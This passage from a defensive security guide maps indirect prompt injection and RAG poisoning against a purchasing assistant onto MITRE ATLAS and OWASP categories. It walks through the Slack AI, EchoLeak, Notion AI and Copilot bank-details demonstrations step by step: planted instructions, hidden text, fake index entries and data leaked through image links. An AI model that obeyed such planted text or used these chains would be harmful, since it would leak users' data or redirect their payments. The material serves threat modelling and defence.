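| Excessive permissions | The tool's account can change any supplier's record | The tool has only the rights of the employee using it |
| Excessive autonomy | Changes take effect immediately | A finance employee confirms changes to bank details |

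With the new tool, the same hostile quotation can cause a theft. An employee asks about pumps, the model calls the tool with the attacker's account number, and the next payment to the competitor goes to the attacker. The quotation might not need an obvious command, because "Our bank details have changed" is a normal sentence in business correspondence.

The most reliable fix is to remove the bank field from the tool, so that no response can change bank details. Limiting the tool to the employee's own rights also helps. A buyer who isn't allowed to edit bank details then can't do so through the assistant, if the accounting system checks the buyer's rights itself, as OWASP recommends. But the call still succeeds if a finance employee with those rights asks about the same quotation. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a model's credentials should also expire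 quickly and be easy to revoke, but neither measure would stop a call that the finance employee's session permits.

OWASP separates these measures from logging and rate limits, which reduce the damage but don't prevent it. A limit of ten record changes an hour would slow an attacker who wanted to redirect every supplier's payments, but it wouldn't stop one who wanted to redirect a single large payment.

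### What an approver can judge

Human approval addresses excessive autonomy. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* calls for it before every high-impact operation. How much it protects depends on what the approver sees.

The screen might show the finance employee a request to approve "Update supplier record for pump order". The employee can't tell from this description that the bank account will change, and if the model wrote it, a hostile quotation may have influenced it. Checkmarx, another security company, has shown that attackers can deceive the people who approve an agent's actions. The application should build the request from the values it is about to use. For a bank change, it could display the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, the document the new number came from and the account that uploaded it. It should also encode these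 values for the screen, and request approval again if any of them changes after approval.

OpenAI applies a similar idea to data leaving a conversation. When its software detects that an agent would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Users can often judge whether information is private. The finance employee has a harder task, because seeing both account numbers displayed correctly doesn't reveal who owns the new account. The check digits in an international account number (IBAN) detect a mistyped digit, but an attacker's real account number passes that test. The employee has to call the supplier on a number already on file, since the phone number in the quotation could also be false.

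Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to adding more approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that an agent behaves slightly differently every time, so nobody can approve its behaviour in advance, and that companies should focus on detecting failures quickly and correcting them. His argument is weaker for some actions, such as changing bank details. An approver can judge that one change without predicting what else the agent will do, and detecting the theft a day later may be too late to recover the money.

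The purchasing company might change 20 bank accounts and 2,000 contact names a month. It has time to make a phone call for each bank change. For contact names, the tool could apply changes immediately and keep the old values so that an employee can undo the changes.

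## How MITRE ATLAS catalogues the path

To steal a competitor's price, the hostile supplier has to write a passage that retrieval will select, get it into the index, make the model obey it and then read the price in a server log. The OWASP categories describe what goes wrong in the application, while MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) lists the attacker's methods and gives each one a number. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, builds the catalogue from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security groups and red teams, which attack systems with their owners' permission.

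### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

ATLAS copies the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of the ways intruders attack ordinary computers and networks. MITRE intends the two to complement each other. If someone breaks into the data vendor's systems with a stolen password, ATT&CK covers the break-in, and ATLAS covers what the altered price list does to the purchasing assistant.

ATLAS started in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Its website opened in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 14 of which MITRE (2021) had imported from ATT&CK. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for July 2026, also has 16 tactics and lists an ATT&CK counterpart for 14 of them. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers every form of access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to use of a product that contains it. AI Attack Staging covers preparation for a particular target, such as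 training a substitute for the embedding model before an inversion attack.

ATLAS and ATT&CK don't always change together. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (*Updates*, 2026). The July file of ATLAS still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, so a team that reports from both catalogues has to decide which of the two new tactics each ATLAS entry belongs under. ATT&CK is also much larger. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part covering company networks.

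### Tactics, techniques and the evidence behind them

A tactic is the attacker's goal at a step, and a technique is a method of reaching it. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, calls these the "why" and the "how". For example, exfiltration is a tactic, and one technique for it is getting a browser to load an image whose address contains a stolen price. Some techniques have sub-techniques for their variants. LLM Prompt Injection is AML.T0051, and its indirect form is AML.T0051.001.

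The catalogue also contains mitigations, which are defenses against particular techniques, and case studies, which break an attack into steps and label each step with a technique. MITRE accepts demonstrations as well as real-world attacks, so a case study isn't proof that a criminal has used the method. Vectra AI's description of the case studies as real-world attacks is therefore too narrow.

For that question ATLAS has had a separate field, technique maturity, since September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

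- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The levels describe the evidence for a technique, and they can lag behind events. In the July 2026 file, Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056) is rated only Feasible, although Kevin Liu extracted the hidden instructions from Bing Chat, a product with real users, in 2023. The sub-technique System Prompt (AML.T0069.002), which covers discovering the same kind of instructions, is rated Demonstrated. A technique's level may therefore depend partly on which entry an example was filed under. A team that sees a technique rated Feasible should check neighbouring entries before concluding that nobody has tried it outside a laboratory.

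### One entry, field by field

RAG Poisoning is the ATLAS name for what the supplier does when it uploads a quotation with a hostile passage. Its entry in the July 2026 file has these fields:

| Field | Content | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | AML.T0070 | The label to put on a threat map; a sub-technique adds a dot and three digits |
| Name | RAG Poisoning | The name for people |
| Description | An attacker puts malicious content into data that a RAG system indexes, so that it affects later conversations | States what counts as this technique and links to related ones |
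| References | None | Sources for the description |
| Created | 12 March 2025 | When the technique entered the catalogue |
| Modified | 27 May 2026 | The last change to the record |
| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI | The kinds of system it applies to |
| ATT&CK reference | None | The counterpart in ATT&CK, if MITRE has named one |
| Maturity | Demonstrated | The strongest evidence that it works |
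| UUID and object type | A long identifier; "technique" | Let software match and sort records |

Under this broad description, the planted content may target one particular question and may consist of false information, instructions to the model or fake index entries. The same label therefore covers both the false delivery time and the command to recommend the supplier, although a filter for commands can catch only the command.

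The platform field helps shorten the list. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) has only "Agentic AI" in this field, so the company can set it aside until its assistant can call tools. The modified date may not show when an entry was last reviewed. Dozens of techniques share the date 27 May 2026, which probably marks a bulk change to the file.

The entry has no field for the tactic, mitigations or case studies, because ATLAS records those links separately. RAG Poisoning seems to have few links to defences. PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes ATLAS data, shows no mitigation for it. MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue that links defences to attacks through the files, programs and other digital objects they both involve. The D3FEND pages for *RAG Poisoning* and *LLM Response Rendering*, which covers the image leak, list no such objects yet. Defences against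 both techniques exist, such as permission filters, source weights and content security policies, but a team that starts from the technique's number may not find them.

### How the catalogue grew

*MITRE ATLAS* (2026), from AICSR, an online archive of reference documents, describes the May 2026 release. The latest full set of totals comes from EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff.

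| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0.0 (June 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 | MITRE |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 | MITRE |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | – | – | – | Vectra AI |
| 2026.05 | 16 | 101 | – | – | – | AICSR |
| Mid-2026 | 16 | 170 in total | (included) | 35 | 57 | EC-Council |

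EC-Council's count of 170 techniques almost certainly includes sub-techniques, since AICSR found 101 top-level techniques a few months earlier. Version 5.0.0 had 112 with sub-techniques included, so the catalogue grew by about half in under a year. The number of tactics does not reflect this growth. It fell below 16 after 2021 and returned to 16 in late 2025, when MITRE added Lateral Movement (spreading from one system to others).

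MITRE was late to add techniques for RAG systems to ATLAS. It created five of the eight entries that matter most for the purchasing map on a single day in March 2025, two years after Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection. An engineer who relied only on ATLAS in 2024 would have found no separate entry for a poisoned index.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents in the September 2025 release, drawing on its own open-source matrix. Several also apply to an assistant without tools. For instance, RAG Databases, a sub-technique of Data from AI Services, covers getting a company's documents by asking the assistant for them. Others concern the discovery of an agent's tools, changes to its configuration, and the passwords it can reach.

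Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE sped up its releases that year to one a month and added a filter for technique maturity to the website. They say a joint project with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. The project also produced scripts that imitate attacks, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots. A company that buys an assistant could test it with these scripts once MITRE publishes them.

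In March 2026 MITRE created an entry for Call Chains (AML.T0084.003), in which an attacker looks for places where an application passes user input or model output to a function that executes it. Another entry, AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), covers malicious tools. MITRE also revised older entries, such as AML.T0086. Zenity's original wording for that entry covered prompts that make an agent send data out through a tool, and MITRE's current definition adds cases where the tool is malicious.

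Frequent releases keep the catalogue current but make old reports harder to read. In September 2025, MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. Publish Poisoned Datasets is a technique in the May 2026 release, but in the July release it is AML.T0115.000, a sub-technique of a broader entry. A threat map should therefore give the release with each technique number, for example "AML.T0070, ATLAS 2026.07".

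### The quotation's route in ATLAS terms

The table follows the hostile quotation from preparation to the browser. Names and maturity levels come from the July 2026 file, except the maturity of indirect injection, which is inferred from Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078). MITRE rates that technique as Demonstrated, and it includes web pages containing a prompt injection, so indirect injection should rank at least as high.

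The tactics need more caution. The tactics for AML.T0064 and AML.T0070 come from PromptRiskDB, an independent site, and the tactic for AML.T0071 comes from *False RAG Entry Injection*, a page on another independent site, insidejob. The tactics for prompt injection and context poisoning come from a personal wiki page titled *MITRE ATLAS*. Where the table says "inferred", the tactic is the one that best fits MITRE's definition of the technique. Anyone citing the tactics in a formal report should check them in the current matrix.

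| Step on the path | ATLAS technique | Tactic | Maturity | OWASP 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier learns which documents the assistant reads | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) | Reconnaissance | Demonstrated | No close match |
| The supplier writes a passage for retrieval to select | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Resource Development (inferred) | Demonstrated | LLM09, once retrieval selects it |
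| The application indexes the quotation (boundaries 1 and 2) | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Persistence | Demonstrated | LLM05, or LLM09 on a narrow definition of poisoning |
| A chunk imitates a separate document (boundary 4) | False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated | LLM01 |
| The model follows an instruction in the chunk | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Execution | At least Demonstrated | LLM01 |
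| The instruction stays in the conversation or a memory | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Persistence | Demonstrated | LLM01 |
| The answer contains a misleading citation or link | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (AML.T0067) | Defense Evasion (inferred) | Demonstrated | LLM07 |
| The browser sends data out by loading an image (boundary 5) | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Exfiltration (inferred) | Demonstrated | LLM10, and LLM02 for the leaked data |

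The company can't observe the first two steps because they take place outside it. It can make the first one harder by not announcing in the tender notice that an AI assistant will read the offers, since that would give a hostile supplier most of the information it needs. But honest suppliers may have good reasons to want to know, and the company may have to tell them. Secrecy is a weak defence anyway, because a supplier can plant an instruction on the chance that a model will read it.

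Retrieval Content Crafting and RAG Poisoning are easy to confuse. Retrieval Content Crafting means writing text that suits likely questions, and RAG Poisoning means getting that text into the index. A supplier with a portal account can get it there with a single upload, but for a stranger without an account, this could be the hardest part of the attack. RAG Poisoning is also the first step at which the company has a chance to stop the attack.

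False RAG Entry Injection exploits the way the application joins chunks. Suppose the supplier's quotation contains a passage formatted as another search result, titled "Internal supplier audit", with an employee's name and a recent date. When retrieval selects the chunk, the model may treat it as two documents, the second written by the company. MITRE notes that because the false document has no record in the index, tools that monitor the data can miss it and nobody can delete it directly. An administrator would have to find and remove the quotation that contains it. Unpredictable labels around each chunk make the imitation less convincing, and citations generated from the index would still name the supplier's file.

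AI Agent Context Poisoning can apply even to the basic purchasing assistant, despite its name. ATLAS lists Generative AI among its platforms, and its Thread sub-technique (AML.T0080.001) needs only an application that resends earlier messages with each new question. A hostile chunk from the first question could then still influence the answer to the fifth. In a chat channel that several buyers share, it could influence answers to people who never asked about pumps.

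Citations (AML.T0067.000), a sub-technique of the entry for misleading output, has three variants: a wrong source, an invented source, and a correctly cited source that the attacker wrote. Having the model give only a chunk number, which ordinary software then checks, prevents invented sources and can expose some wrong ones. It doesn't help when the source is the attacker's, as when the assistant correctly cites a quotation that contains a false delivery time.

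Other entries apply to particular files or attackers. LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) covers text in tiny print, in the colour of the page, or in a file's metadata. It is a poor fit for the budget cell that Excel displays in thousands, because nothing in that cell is hidden. RAG Databases (AML.T0085.000) applies when a buyer asks the assistant for prices they have no right to see. RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) applies when someone asks for a password that was saved in a note and copied by the indexer.

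Some of these techniques don't fit their tactics well. MITRE defines Execution as getting malicious code to run, but no foreign code runs when a model follows a sentence in a quotation. Elevation of privilege in STRIDE had the same problem. Persistence means keeping a foothold, but the upload that poisons the index is also how the supplier first gets in. These mismatches are mostly harmless if the team uses the technique's number and treats the tactic as a rough heading. They matter more when managers count attacks by tactic, because they could see nothing under Initial Access and conclude that outsiders can't get in.

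### What the matrix can't tell a defender

The columns of the ATLAS matrix are tactics, and Execution comes before Persistence. That order suits an intruder who runs a program and then arranges to keep access. The hostile quotation works in the reverse order, sitting in the index for weeks (Persistence) before a question brings it into the context and the model follows it (Execution). The matrix isn't meant to show the order of steps in a particular system, and the links between entries give only hints of it, such as the link from RAG Poisoning back to Gather RAG-Indexed Targets.

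MITRE's investigators add the sequence themselves. When MITRE (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without constant human oversight, the team labelled the attackers' behaviour with ATLAS techniques, drew the attack flow, and only then identified chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. The purchasing map shows, as a list of technique numbers would not, that chunks and attachments both pass through the context assembler, which makes it a likely chokepoint for planted instructions.

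ATLAS also omits trust boundaries. A supplier who uploads a hostile quotation, an employee who adds a misleading note and an intruder who alters the data vendor's price list can all cause RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070). The supplier's text and the price list enter at boundary 1, and the employee's note enters at boundary 3. Checking new suppliers helps only against the hostile supplier, and verifying the vendor's file against an independently published hash might help only against the intruder. If the map shows AML.T0070 once, beside the index, a reviewer may mark it as handled after securing only one of the three routes.

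Cunningham and Dotter say the maturity filter helps prioritise threats, but maturity doesn't measure likelihood. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation is Realized and LLM Response Rendering is only Demonstrated, so a team that sorted by maturity would deal with tools first. But the basic purchasing assistant has no tools, so the first attack can't happen there. The second could work today if the browser loads images from any domain. Likelihood depends on who can write to the index, what they would gain and which controls already exist, and the company has to supply that information itself.

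A technique also doesn't identify the defect that makes an attack possible. Suppose two applications both have LLM Response Rendering marked at the browser. One sends no content security policy, so its developers need to write one, while the other's policy allows a domain that forwards requests, which its developers need to remove. MITRE lists software weaknesses in a separate catalogue, and the national vulnerability records describe faults in particular products, such as the one in Tika. A useful note on the map would therefore give both the technique and the defect, as in "AML.T0077 at the browser: images load from any domain", so that a developer knows what to change.

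ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks, so it also has no entry for ordinary mistakes. If the model misreads 14 weeks as 4 without an attacker's involvement, OWASP's LLM07 applies but no ATLAS technique does. ATLAS does cover an attacker planting the same false figure, even though the result looks identical to the buyer.

### Three other ways to sort the same attacks

Other classifications fill some of these gaps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI. It then classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities. For generative AI, the goals are to make the system unavailable, damage the integrity of its output, extract private information or enable misuse, which means getting the model to help with something its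 developer forbids.

ATLAS groups attacks with these different objectives under RAG Poisoning. A planted text that changes a delivery time attacks integrity, one that makes the assistant refuse to answer attacks availability, and one that causes a competitor's price to be sent to a server attacks privacy. The distinction matters for testing because testers who check only for false answers will count a refusal as a successful defence.

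The attacker capabilities in the NIST taxonomy describe the attackers on the purchasing map well. An outside supplier has resource control, meaning it can change material that the model reads while in use, but it lacks query access because it can't ask the model questions. A malicious employee has both. The taxonomy places knowledge-base poisoning under indirect prompt injection, whereas the OWASP AI Exchange separates planted instructions from other manipulation of retrieved data. Two reports on the same false delivery time could therefore use different names for the attack, so a team comparing them should look at what the attacker planted.

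The survey by Xu and colleagues sorts RAG attacks by the part of the pipeline where they mainly work. Its categories are close to the steps on the purchasing map, so an engineer can go from a step to the research about it. This is harder with ATLAS, which spreads the techniques for one step over several tactics. But a single hostile quotation affects several parts of the pipeline, and the survey classifies each paper by the main one. An engineer who looked only under context assembly could miss a paper on planted text, even though the text does its damage there.

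Nouyep and colleagues take a more formal approach, using a meta-model for the security of RAG systems. It specifies what kinds of element a description may contain and how they relate, so different teams could use it to describe different applications in the same terms. They found that threats concentrate at ingestion, which accounts for roughly a third of the attacks they catalogued, while output integrity receives little coverage.

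| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the supplier's planted instruction goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | The attacker's goal and method | AML.T0070 at the index, then AML.T0051.001 in the context |
| NIST taxonomy | The attacker's objective and capability | Indirect prompt injection through resource control; an attack on integrity if it changes the recommendation |
| Xu and colleagues | The part of the pipeline | Content planted before retrieval |
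| Nouyep and colleagues | Elements of a RAG system and their relations | Document ingestion |

The concentration of attacks at ingestion agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that most attack papers rely mainly on planting content before retrieval. Their share, roughly two thirds, is higher partly because they count papers, while Nouyep and colleagues count attacks. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since both reviews draw on published research about the same systems and probably share many sources. Planting text in a public collection is also a convenient experiment, because a researcher can download millions of Wikipedia passages, add a few false ones and measure the answers automatically.

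Output integrity is harder to study that way. The success of a misleading citation depends on whether a buyer opens the source, and measuring this requires human participants and a realistic task. The thin coverage may therefore reflect the difficulty of the experiments more than a lack of danger. ATLAS helps somewhat because it accepts demonstrations from security teams as well as academic work, and it has separate entries for manipulated citations and for data that leaks when a response is displayed. A team that began with the meta-model should add both to its map and test them in its own web page, where buyers will see the answers.

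## Documented attacks traced from file to response

The hostile supplier is invented, but researchers have carried out similar attacks on products that many companies use. Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Notion AI each leaked private data in a demonstration, and the published accounts are detailed enough to place the steps on a threat map. OWASP released its 2026 numbers after all three demonstrations, so these tables apply the labels retroactively.

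### Slack AI, August 2024

Slack is a workplace messaging service, and Slack AI answers questions from a company's messages. It searches the user's private channels and every public channel, including those the user never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could use this to steal an API key that a developer had saved in a private channel. An API key is a password that one program uses to log in to another.

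| Step | What happened | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS | Control that would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planting | The attacker opened a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction | LLM05, or LLM09 on a narrow definition of poisoning | AML.T0070 | Searching only channels the user has joined |
| Retrieval | The developer's question about the key fetched both the private message and the attacker's post | LLM09 | AML.T0066 | Keeping private messages and strangers' posts in separate contexts |
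| Obedience | The model followed the instruction in the post | LLM01 | AML.T0051.001 | None reliably; marking and detectors lower the odds |
| Response | The answer showed an error message and a link whose address contained the key | LLM10 | AML.T0067 | Creating links only to approved addresses |
| Exfiltration | The developer clicks, and the attacker's server logs the key | LLM02 | AML.T0077 (closest match) | The same restriction on links |

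Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* explains that the attacker needed an account in the company's Slack workspace but didn't need to know the key or belong to the private channel. On the purchasing map, this attacker is closer to the malicious employee than to the outside supplier.

Slack AI's answer cited only the developer's private channel, and the attacker's post didn't appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, Slack AI's answer contained a phishing link and did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were partly random. An investigator would therefore need the retriever's record of which messages entered the context.

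PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that members were meant to be able to search public channels. Slack was right that retrieval had respected its permissions, since the developer was allowed to read both messages. The leak became possible when the two messages entered the same context and the application turned the result into a link. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* shows that ATLAS classes the case as an exercise rather than an attack by criminals.

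Slack AI also began to search uploaded files on 14 August. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change, so it had not tested its prediction that a PDF with a hidden instruction would have the same effect, even if the PDF's author had no Slack account.

### EchoLeak, 2025

Aim Labs, a security research team, discovered EchoLeak, an attack in which an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a company's internal data by sending a single email. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls the technique an LLM scope violation, because text from outside the company directs the model to data inside it.

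| Step | What happened | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS | Control that would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planting | An outsider sent an employee an email that Copilot could search | LLM05 or LLM09 | AML.T0070 | Leaving outside mail out of the search |
| Retrieval | The employee's question brought the email into a context with internal data | LLM09 | AML.T0066 | Answering from outside mail and internal files separately |
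| Obedience | The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and the model followed it | LLM01 | AML.T0051.001 | None reliably; the classifier was already there |
| Response | The answer contained an outside address that Microsoft's link filter missed | LLM10 | AML.T0077 | Building links and images only from the application's own records |
| Exfiltration | The browser fetched an image through a Microsoft service that the content security policy allowed | LLM10 and LLM02 | AML.T0077 | A policy that lists no domain able to forward requests |

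"Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, only use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack as a chain of bypasses, including one for the injection classifier and one for the link filter. One email got through all of Copilot's layers of defence. An attacker can design a single message to get past each layer in turn.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw became public in June, registered as CVE-2025-32711 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to install anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports that there was no evidence of malicious use. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a browser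 fetching an image from a Microsoft service looks like ordinary traffic.

### Notion AI, January 2026

Notion is a program for shared documents, with an assistant that can read and edit them. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack in which the victim uploads the harmful file. A recruiter attaches an applicant's résumé to a conversation with the assistant and asks it to update the notes in a hiring tracker.

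| Step | What happened | OWASP 2026 | ATLAS | Control that would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload | The PDF held an instruction in tiny white letters under a white image | LLM01 | AML.T0068 | Comparing the visible page with the extracted text |
| Obedience | The model read the résumé together with the tracker and followed the instruction | LLM01 | AML.T0051.001 | None reliably |
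| Action | The assistant put the tracker's text into an image address and saved the image in the document | LLM03 | AML.T0053 | Saving edits only after approval |
| Exfiltration | The recruiter's browser requested the image, and the attacker's server logged the text | LLM10 and LLM02 | AML.T0077 | Blocking outside images |

This table has no retrieval step because the recruiter put the file straight into the context. The attacker therefore didn't have to write a passage that would rank highly for a future question.

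Notion showed the recruiter a warning with a choice to trust or reject the outside site, but only after the application had saved the edit and the browser had requested the image. Rejecting the site could not stop the data from leaving. The data included salary expectations, comments on candidates and diversity hiring goals.

Notion also uses an LLM to scan uploads for malicious content. PromptArmor did not focus on bypassing this scan, because an attacker could put the same instruction in a web page or another source that Notion didn't appear to scan. The demonstration therefore gives little information about how often the scan catches a malicious résumé.

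PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 December 2025 through HackerOne, a service that receives such reports for companies. HackerOne's reviewers closed the report as not applicable five days later. Notion's team learned of it only after PromptArmor published on 7 January, and deployed a fix for document edits that night. PromptArmor had also found unsafe images in the drafting assistant of Notion's email product, but Notion did not mention this when it announced the fix.

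Blocking images would not have stopped data from leaking through the web search tool of Notion's agent. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after data leak* describes an earlier demonstration in which the security company CodeIntegrity made a PDF look like a customer feedback report and hid an instruction in it for the agent to send client data to an outside server through that tool. PromptArmor advises companies that want less untrusted text in Notion AI to turn web search off. Users can also require confirmation for each web request.

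### False bank details with a reputable citation

Some attacks cause harm without sending any data out. In August 2024, researchers from Zenity made Copilot give an employee the wrong bank account for a vendor. Torkura (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, explains that Copilot added received emails to the material it searched. The attacker's email contained the attacker's account details, text written to match questions about bank transfers, and an instruction to control Copilot's answer.

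Copilot presented the attacker's account number and cited a legitimate-looking file as the source. The scenario ends with the employee transferring money to the attacker, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*. PromptRiskDB lists the case as an exercise, so no vendor lost a payment.

The email poisons the index (LLM05 or LLM09, AML.T0070), the model follows the email's instruction (LLM01, AML.T0051.001), and the employee believes the answer (LLM07, AML.T0067.000 for the citation). A content security policy would not have helped, because the attack needs no image or link in the answer. The employee sends the money through the company's own payment system.

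Software that compared the account number with the cited file would presumably have found a mismatch. A safer design takes bank details only from the accounting system and never from retrieved text. PromptRiskDB's *Citations* shows no defence linked to this technique, although both controls are simple.

The ATLAS labels fit this case unusually well because Zenity and MITRE used it to develop several of them, including RAG Poisoning and Retrieval Content Crafting. However, ATLAS files manipulated citations under the Defense Evasion tactic, so a team that searches its map for thefts under Exfiltration would miss this attack. Adding AML.T0048.000 (Financial Harm), under Impact, shows the loss on the map.

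### Attempts and successes in the wild

Researchers carried out all four of these attacks. Evidence of real-world use comes mainly from public web pages, where anyone can leave instructions for an AI system that reads the page.

*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page for "military glasses" that the team found in December 2025. The page contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that check advertisements. Some used invisible text, and others used encoded text or several languages. The attackers had labelled the methods in the page's code. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against a working ad checker.

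Unit 42 identified 22 techniques for constructing and hiding injections in its data. The most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data at 14.2% and getting past content moderation at 9.5%. These percentages reflect what the attackers intended. Unit 42 also rated severity by intent, because defenders can seldom see which attempts work. An instruction on a web page for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no system that reads the page has a database.

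The report describes injection as actively weaponised, which is fair if that refers to attempts. The report doesn't establish that attackers are achieving their goals.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common the attempts are. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates.

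In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Many were meant to protect content from AI systems or to detect automated visitors, and the most common template was a request for random numbers. Most of the injections were not attempts to steal anything. About 1,500 in the full collection were attempts to manipulate a reputation, which is closer to what a dishonest supplier would want.

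Google also searched Common Crawl and reported in April 2026 that the attempts were mostly unsophisticated. Its researchers found few that tried to exfiltrate data, and no significant use of the exfiltration methods that security researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could represent a small number of pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint published similar findings the same week.

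A purchasing company can't use the web figures as the likelihood that a supplier will attack it. Common Crawl doesn't contain files from private portals, and a supplier competing for an order has a stronger motive to attack than most website owners. Both searches also started from typical injection phrases, so they would miss a false delivery time.

To find out whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different ones from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise those pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The format mattered a great deal:

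| What the model received | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was the most dangerous format because converting a page to it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. A parser that reduces a quotation to plain text removes the same signs. The low rate for raw responses partly reflects pages that were too long for some models, so it doesn't mean that models resist injections better in that format.

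In six runs, the model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway, so a warning in an answer does not prove that the attack failed. The experiment covered only summaries, and Khodayari and colleagues caution that it did not test complete agents with tools and safeguards.

### Ranking a path with invented numbers

The cases show that data leaks only if every step in an attack works. A team can rank such attacks by assigning a probability to each step. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

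Suppose the hostile supplier's hidden instruction survives extraction with probability 0.9 per file. Retrieval selects its chunk for 0.3 of queries, and the model obeys 0.05 of the times it receives the chunk. If nothing blocks the way out, the chance that one query causes a leak is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0135, or 1.35%.

Now suppose employees ask 100 questions while the chunk is in the index. The parser extracts the file only once, so that probability applies once. If the instruction got through, each query has a 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 chance of causing a leak and a 0.985 chance of not causing one. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

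0.9 × (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.70, or about 70%.

A company that looked only at the 1.35% would badly underestimate the risk from this path. The next table also gives results for a model that obeys a tenth as often.

| Queries while the chunk is in the index | Obedience 0.05 | Obedience 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.35% | 0.135% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 70% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 70% |

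The better model greatly reduces the risk over 100 queries, but over 1,000 the risk is back to about 70%. It can't exceed 90% because in the other 10% of cases the instruction never left the file.

**Persistence.** An attachment is certain to reach the context, so one question about it carries a risk of 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, more than three times the risk of one query to the index. But the risk from the indexed chunk accumulates with every colleague's question. Removing the chunk after 20 queries instead of 100 would reduce that risk from 70% to about 23%, so the company needs to be able to find and delete a supplier's chunks quickly.

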